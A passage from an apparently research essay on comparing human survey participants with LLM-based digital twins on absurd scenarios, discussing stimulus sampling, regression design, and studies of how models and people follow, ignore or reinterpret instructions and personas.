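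Averages also treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 5 to 6, which may not be how participants use the scale. As a check, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V, a measure of association that treats answers as categories rather than numbers. It can detect differences that averages miss. For example, if everyone rates one mirror 4, while half the participants rate the other 1 and half rate it 7, both averages are 4 even though the mirrors clearly had different effects. As with any unsigned measure, chance alone usually pushes Cramér's V above zero, so the analyst should compare it with the values obtained by shuffling the version labels at random.

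### Three scenarios are a small sample

The Columbia survey had 1,001 participants, so it estimates quite precisely how similar Americans respond to those particular mirrors. It provides much less information about absurd scenarios in general, because it includes only three pairs.

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells one of his examples. Two experimenters want to know whether people handle nouns or verbs better, when in fact there is no difference. Each picks a few nouns and a few verbs and tests many people on them. One happens to pick easy nouns and finds a highly significant advantage for nouns, while the other happens to pick easy verbs and finds the opposite. Each result would hold up with new participants but not with new words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny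 applied the idea to social psychology experiments in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012).

Language models can make the problem worse, because changes that hardly affect people's answers may greatly affect a model's. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to count how often "mango" appeared in 500 lists of 15 words. It was right 61% of the time when the question came before the list and 89% when a slightly reworded question came after it. With lists of 20 words, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" cut its accuracy from 48% to 30%. The researchers concluded that human intuition is an unreliable guide to which details can be ignored.

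In the Columbia survey's everyday scenarios, people's condition effect was larger than the twins' by 0.34 points for the team project and 0.59 for the puzzle, but 0.45 smaller for the bed scenario. Peng and colleagues combined the three and found an average difference of 0.16, with a standard error of 0.06 (p = .006). Their regression allowed some scenarios to receive higher ratings than others, but it assumed that the gap between people and twins was the same in every scenario. If we instead treat the three gaps as a sample from a larger set of possible scenarios, the average is still 0.16, but its standard error rises to 0.31 and the p-value to .66.

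The absurd pairs give a similar result when analysed this way. The differences in sensitivity, −0.02, 0.07 and 0.33, average 0.13 with a standard error of 0.10. With only three values, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.32 to 0.58. So the survey does not show whether people are generally more sensitive or less sensitive than twins to absurd scenarios.

More participants would barely help. The squared standard error of the average difference has two parts:

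(spread of the true differences between scenarios)² / number of scenarios + (sampling error)²

Recruiting more people reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.4 between scenarios, a guess between the observed spreads of 0.18 for the absurd pairs and 0.54 for the everyday scenarios. The table compares two ways to use about 3,000 ratings from people and 3,000 from their twins.

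| Design | Error from sampling participants | Error from sampling scenarios | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scenario pairs, 1,000 people each | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 30 scenario pairs, 100 people each | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

In both designs, 1,000 people could answer three items each. Spreading the answers over 30 pairs more than halves the standard error without adding participants, but someone has to write 30 good pairs. Each pair's own effect also becomes much less certain, with a noise floor of about 0.25 points in each group, so this design works best when the writer has predicted the direction of each effect and can keep the signs.

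The regression then needs terms for scenarios as well as for participants. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), which compared people and models on a language test in several languages, treated participants and test items as crossed random factors, meaning that the same items recur across many participants. When comparing people with models, the researchers gave each item its own starting level to allow for some items being harder than others. An experiment with absurd scenarios must also let the condition effect and the gap between people and models vary by scenario, because the analyst wants to generalise both.

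Even a correct regression generalises only to scenarios like those in the sample. If one person writes all 30 pairs and half of them involve talking furniture, the results apply only to that writer's idea of the absurd. Several writers working from a written definition would produce a broader sample. It also helps to word each scenario in two or three ways that mean the same thing, since the counting experiments suggest that the choice of wording might affect a model's answers.

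## What a difference between people and models shows

A well-measured difference between people and models still needs an explanation, and that explanation can rest on an untested assumption about people. In 2022, Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick gave language models reasoning problems with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and the models did about as well as with proper ones. Webson and Pavlick doubted that models use instructions as people do, because they assumed that people would do much worse with the flawed instructions. They and two colleagues tested that assumption a year later.

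### Testing people first

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) gave participants yes-or-no problems made of two short texts. The underlying task was to decide whether the second text followed from the first. Some problems had a proper instruction to do this task, while others had a misleading instruction to do a different one, such as deciding whether the first text was sports news. Others had an irrelevant instruction, which was a stray remark, for example that soup stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds. The rest had no instruction. In the misleading problems, the two tasks always had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the participant had done.

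The researchers collected 597 responses on Mechanical Turk and excluded the 93 fastest. Each person saw one test problem, without feedback, and then four control problems. The models are now old. T0++ and Flan-T5 date from 2022, and the researchers also used GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives the median share of answers that were correct for the underlying task. With misleading instructions, a low score means the participant followed them.

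| Instruction | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Irrelevant | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Misleading | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

People did almost as well with a remark about fish stock as with a proper instruction, apparently because they disregarded the remark and guessed the question. A model that does the same is therefore behaving like a person. The misleading instructions did reveal a difference, because people mostly followed them while T0++, Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 mostly kept doing the underlying task. GPT-4's median was close to people's, but its scores for individual misleading instructions ranged from 0 to 1.

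Difficulty with the underlying task does not explain people's low score. The 384 people who solved both control problems on that task had nearly the same median, 0.29. The median was 0 among the 238 people who correctly followed misleading instructions in the other two control problems, although Webson and colleagues acknowledge that this check favours people who take instructions literally.

Some people also reinterpreted their instructions. In a pilot with 13 students, one student was asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical. Nearly all of them were, so the student decided that grammar might also cover whether a statement was valid, and answered on that basis.

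A claim that a model behaves unlike people needs data from people. Webson and Pavlick had assumed that people depend on their instructions, whereas the obedience idea depends on people dismissing absurd ones. The human data at least partly contradicted both assumptions. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) found similarly mixed results in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They varied the instructions for judging emotion and offensiveness, and gave the same versions to people and five models. Using a different set of answer labels changed the judgements of both, but typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models.

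### Five explanations

Once people have taken the test, at least five explanations can account for how far a model's ratings shift between two versions of an absurd scenario.

| Explanation | What happens to the model's condition effect | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model complies literally, accepting the premise and answering from inside it | It is as large as the premise justifies | Ask about a consequence that the text never mentions |
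| The model reads the answer off the wording | It follows words such as "shadows", whatever the premise implies | Write a pair in which the words and the premise favour opposite answers |
| The model imitates a reluctant person | It shrinks | Remove the profile, or compare the twins of people who played along with the twins of people who did not |
| Typical answers pull the rating towards them | It shrinks | Ask the same outcome question after a plausible scenario and see whether that effect shrinks by a similar share |
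| The model has a different idea from people of what the scenario implies | It can grow, shrink or reverse | After the rating, ask people and models to describe what each version would be like |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. People, too, can take their answers from the wording, and they disagree about what a scenario implies.

### When models react more

If a model's ratings shift further than people's, the obedience idea would explain the difference as the model accepting a premise that people dismissed. The best test is to tell a randomly chosen half of the human participants to take the premise seriously, however silly it seems. If their condition effect then grows to match the model's, people had been dismissing the premise. If it stays the same, the model is probably reacting to the wording or reading more into the scenario than people do. The description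 question and the conflicting pair can distinguish between these two explanations.

The test also needs a plausible pair, because many models overreact to ordinary cues such as default options. If a model overreacts just as much to a late teammate as to an absurd cue, it isn't especially deferential to nonsense. Reluctance and a tendency to give typical answers can't explain a larger effect in models than in people, since both make effects smaller. The true difference may be even larger than the one measured.

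Comparing models only with each other would test the idea most directly, since the idea concerns training. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) suggests comparing models at different stages of training to find out why digital twins behave as they do. For absurd scenarios, the experimenter would test one model before and after instruction tuning. If tuning makes a model obedient, and obedience makes it sensitive, the tuned version's answers should shift further. This comparison is awkward in practice because an untuned model only continues text. The experimenter has to present the survey as a half-completed document, and the model may fill it in carelessly.

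### When people react more

If the model shifts less than people do, there are more possible causes, and the experimenter can test them in order. The first step is to remove the personal profile. If the model's effect grows, either the request to be someone else or the length of the profile was reducing it, and a profile of the same length with nothing personal in it would show which. If nothing changes, the next step is to tell the model directly to accept the premise. A larger effect would then mean that the model had not treated accepting the scenario as required.

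If the effect is small even then, the model may be giving typical answers, missing the altered words or treating the versions as alike. Its answers about consequences should help distinguish these explanations. If it correctly works out how heavy the shadow is in each version but still reports the same tiredness, it has detected the difference but given it little weight.

Imitation of reluctant people does not easily explain why the twins' average effect is smaller than people's. Suppose a third of people refuse to play along, and their twins imitate them perfectly. The people's average already includes those refusals, so the twins' average should equal it. A smaller effect means that the model's answers reflect more reluctance than people showed, which is a failure of imitation. To detect faithful imitation, the experimenter has to ask people how silly they found the scenario and check whether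 the twins of those who found it silly shift less than the other twins.

The people need checking too, because their larger effect may simply come from how well each version's wording goes with the word "authentic".

### When they move in opposite directions

Reluctance or a pull towards typical answers can reduce a model's effect to a half or a tenth of its size, but neither can turn it negative. A real crossover must therefore come from the wording or from different ideas of what the scenario implies. For example, people might picture the early echo as lonely, while a model associates it with prophecy. Their descriptions of the two echoes would probably show this difference.

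Crossovers also occur in sensible scenarios. Zhang and Ma tested twins on the sunk-cost effect, people's tendency to persist with something because they have already invested in it. Twins from five of the six models showed the opposite effect. Those twins failed to predict people, but the result doesn't show whether they did what the question asked.

The first step is to run the scenario again, because when both effects are small, as with the Columbia echoes, chance alone can give them opposite signs.

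### When there is no difference

Equal effects in people and models are as ambiguous as unequal ones. Both groups may have accepted the premise, followed the wording or ignored the scenario. Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose people shift their ratings by 0.75 points. A model that reads twice as much into the premise would shift by 1.5 points, but if it also moves its ratings halfway back toward typical answers, its shift is 0.75 too.

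A version without any scenario will usually identify a group that ignored the text, and a pair of items with conflicting wording will identify one that matched words. Errors that cancel out are harder to detect in a single item, but they are unlikely to balance exactly in thirty different ones, so a match across many scenarios is much stronger evidence than a single match. This all assumes that the experiment was precise enough to detect a difference.

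### What this means for the Columbia twins

The simple form of the obedience idea predicts that the condition has a small effect on people's ratings and a larger one on the twins'. The mirror results contradict both parts, since people's ratings differed by 0.88 points between conditions and the twins' by only 0.56. For the other pairs, the 95% intervals are consistent with the twins being more sensitive than people, by up to about a third of a point for the echoes and a fifth for the smells. A weak form of the idea could therefore hold for some scenarios, but the results would have shown it if these twins were much more obedient than people.

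The everyday scenarios suggest that absurdity had little to do with the twins' smaller effect for the mirrors. The twins' effect was 64% of people's for the mirrors, 51% for the puzzle and 23% for the late teammate. A pull towards typical answers could produce all three smaller effects. It cannot explain the bed scenario, where the twins shifted almost five times as far as people did. Their answers there presumably reflect a different assumption from people's about how worrying a sharp pain in the foot is.

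None of this shows that people imagined being mirrors. They may have rated the late mirror lower because of the word "shadows", or because they thought of a video call with a long delay.

The difference also doesn't show that models ignore instructions. The twins' shift was more than five standard errors from zero, so the scenario clearly affected their answers. Each twin had also been told to answer as a particular person, and GPT-4.1 may have predicted that this person would react with restraint. The obvious next experiment would be to run the mirrors on GPT-4.1 without a profile, and again with a plain request to accept the premise.

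### Following, predicting and imagining

Discussions of such results often run together three claims about a model:

- It follows instructions, meaning that it does what the prompt asks.
- It predicts how people follow them, including where people refuse, misread or lose interest.
- It has something like imagination, meaning that it forms some internal counterpart of the scene and answers from that.

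A study of simulated children shows that the first two can differ within a single reply. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one story, Maxi leaves his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The parent asks where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often get this wrong because they don't yet keep track of what Maxi hasn't seen. Most children can answer correctly by about four and a half.

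The simulated children generally used more complex language and answered more accurately as their age rose. The researchers concluded that models can play down their abilities to suit a role. But GPT-4 often gave the right answer in the chocolate story even when simulating a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old replied "Cup-cup! Choco!", which is baby talk for the correct answer. The model sounded like a toddler, as instructed, but failed to predict what a toddler would think. In another conversation, a model added a note explaining that a two-year-old would not understand Maxi's beliefs and would therefore say the cupboard, which is the answer a child who did understand them would give.

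Milička and colleagues argue that this kind of test measures the persona rather than the model behind it. If so, the modest reaction to the mirrors comes from GPT-4.1 playing a survey participant, and the model might react quite differently when playing a novelist.

Other studies of simulated pupils mainly test one of the two abilities. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to play a pupil who is weak at maths and makes realistic mistakes. They tested whether the models followed the instruction, but did not check whether the mistakes resembled those of real pupils. OpenAI's o1 changed its style of reasoning to suit the role but still solved 99% of the problems, the same as without a role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99% to 74%, and to 27% when the researchers asked it to revise its answers to fit the role better.

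*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) tested whether models could predict how children answer reading tests, using results from 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren. The children in the comparison group averaged 69%. Six models told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 96% and 98.5%. Random guessing averaged 38%, but its scores were spread more like the children's than any model's were. The gap narrowed when the researchers limited how much of each text a model could use to answer.

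The more capable models in that study imitated children slightly worse. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) found roughly the reverse in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* They gave each simulated pupil a detailed list of what the pupil knew and misunderstood, then replayed moments when an earlier simulation had shown too much knowledge. More capable models generally repeated the mistake less often. Both findings could hold if capability helps a model follow a list of limits but does not help it guess where a ten-year-old's limits lie. This is a conjecture, because the two studies also used different subjects and measures. If it is right, future models may get better at accepting absurd premises but not at predicting who will accept them.

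Zhang and Ma tested whether twins built from the same panel as the Columbia ones reproduced 16 effects that the panel's human members had shown in well-known tests of judgement. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. Most failures came from answering too sensibly. When asked to guess which of two outcomes would come up over a series of trials, all the models always chose the likelier one. This is the best strategy, but only 30% of people used it. When people guess the number of African countries, their answers usually drift towards a number mentioned in the question, but the twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, 99.95% of the time.

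The twins predicted people badly in these tasks because they followed the instructions well. DeepSeek's V4-Flash reproduced 11 effects and Google's Gemma 4 only 5, but there is no evidence in the results that Gemma was worse at following instructions.

The same study also shows that a model can recognise a premise but hardly use it. The researchers gave twins the date of a survey from the Covid pandemic, or news from that week, and confirmed that the models usually recognised this information. Yet the information barely changed how well they predicted people's answers. Similarly, a twin could pass a comprehension check on the 11-minute delay even if the delay did not affect its rating.

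A model can also predict people's choices well without following instructions. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on answers from psychology experiments to predict people's choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took four tasks on which it did this especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained. A model that obeyed would have predicted people's choices poorly, but Centaur still predicted them better than cognitive models designed for those tasks. On two of the four, it did so even when the researchers deleted everything except the choices. Its predictions were better with the original instructions, so it made some use of them, but a person's past choices evidently help a lot in predicting the next one.

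An experimenter could adapt this check for absurd scenarios by keeping the description of the mirror but replacing the request to imagine it with an instruction to disregard the passage. If a model's ratings shift as much as before, the model is responding to the passage rather than the request. Some human participants should also get the new instruction, because people may not be able to disregard the passage either.

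The Columbia survey is mainly evidence about prediction. The twins correctly predicted the direction of the mirror effect but not its size, and they got the direction of the smell effect wrong. The survey could not isolate whether GPT-4.1 follows an instruction to imagine something absurd, because the prompt also asked the model to be someone else.

Good performance on a task that seems to need imagination is weak evidence that a model has it. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025) reports that models including GPT-5 and the o3 family can solve newly written problems of a kind that psychologists had thought required visual imagery. The researchers attribute this to reasoning through a chain of statements about shapes, which doesn't require a picture. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) similarly reports that models did well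 at judging which sensory experiences are alike, a skill they can learn from language, but that their ratings of vividness did not relate to one another as people's do.

Ratings of mirrors and echoes are even weaker evidence, for people as well as models. A person can work out that a mirror whose reflection appears 11 minutes late is misleading, and rate its authenticity at 2, without picturing it. This is true both of someone who forms no mental images and of someone with vivid imagery who didn't bother to use it.
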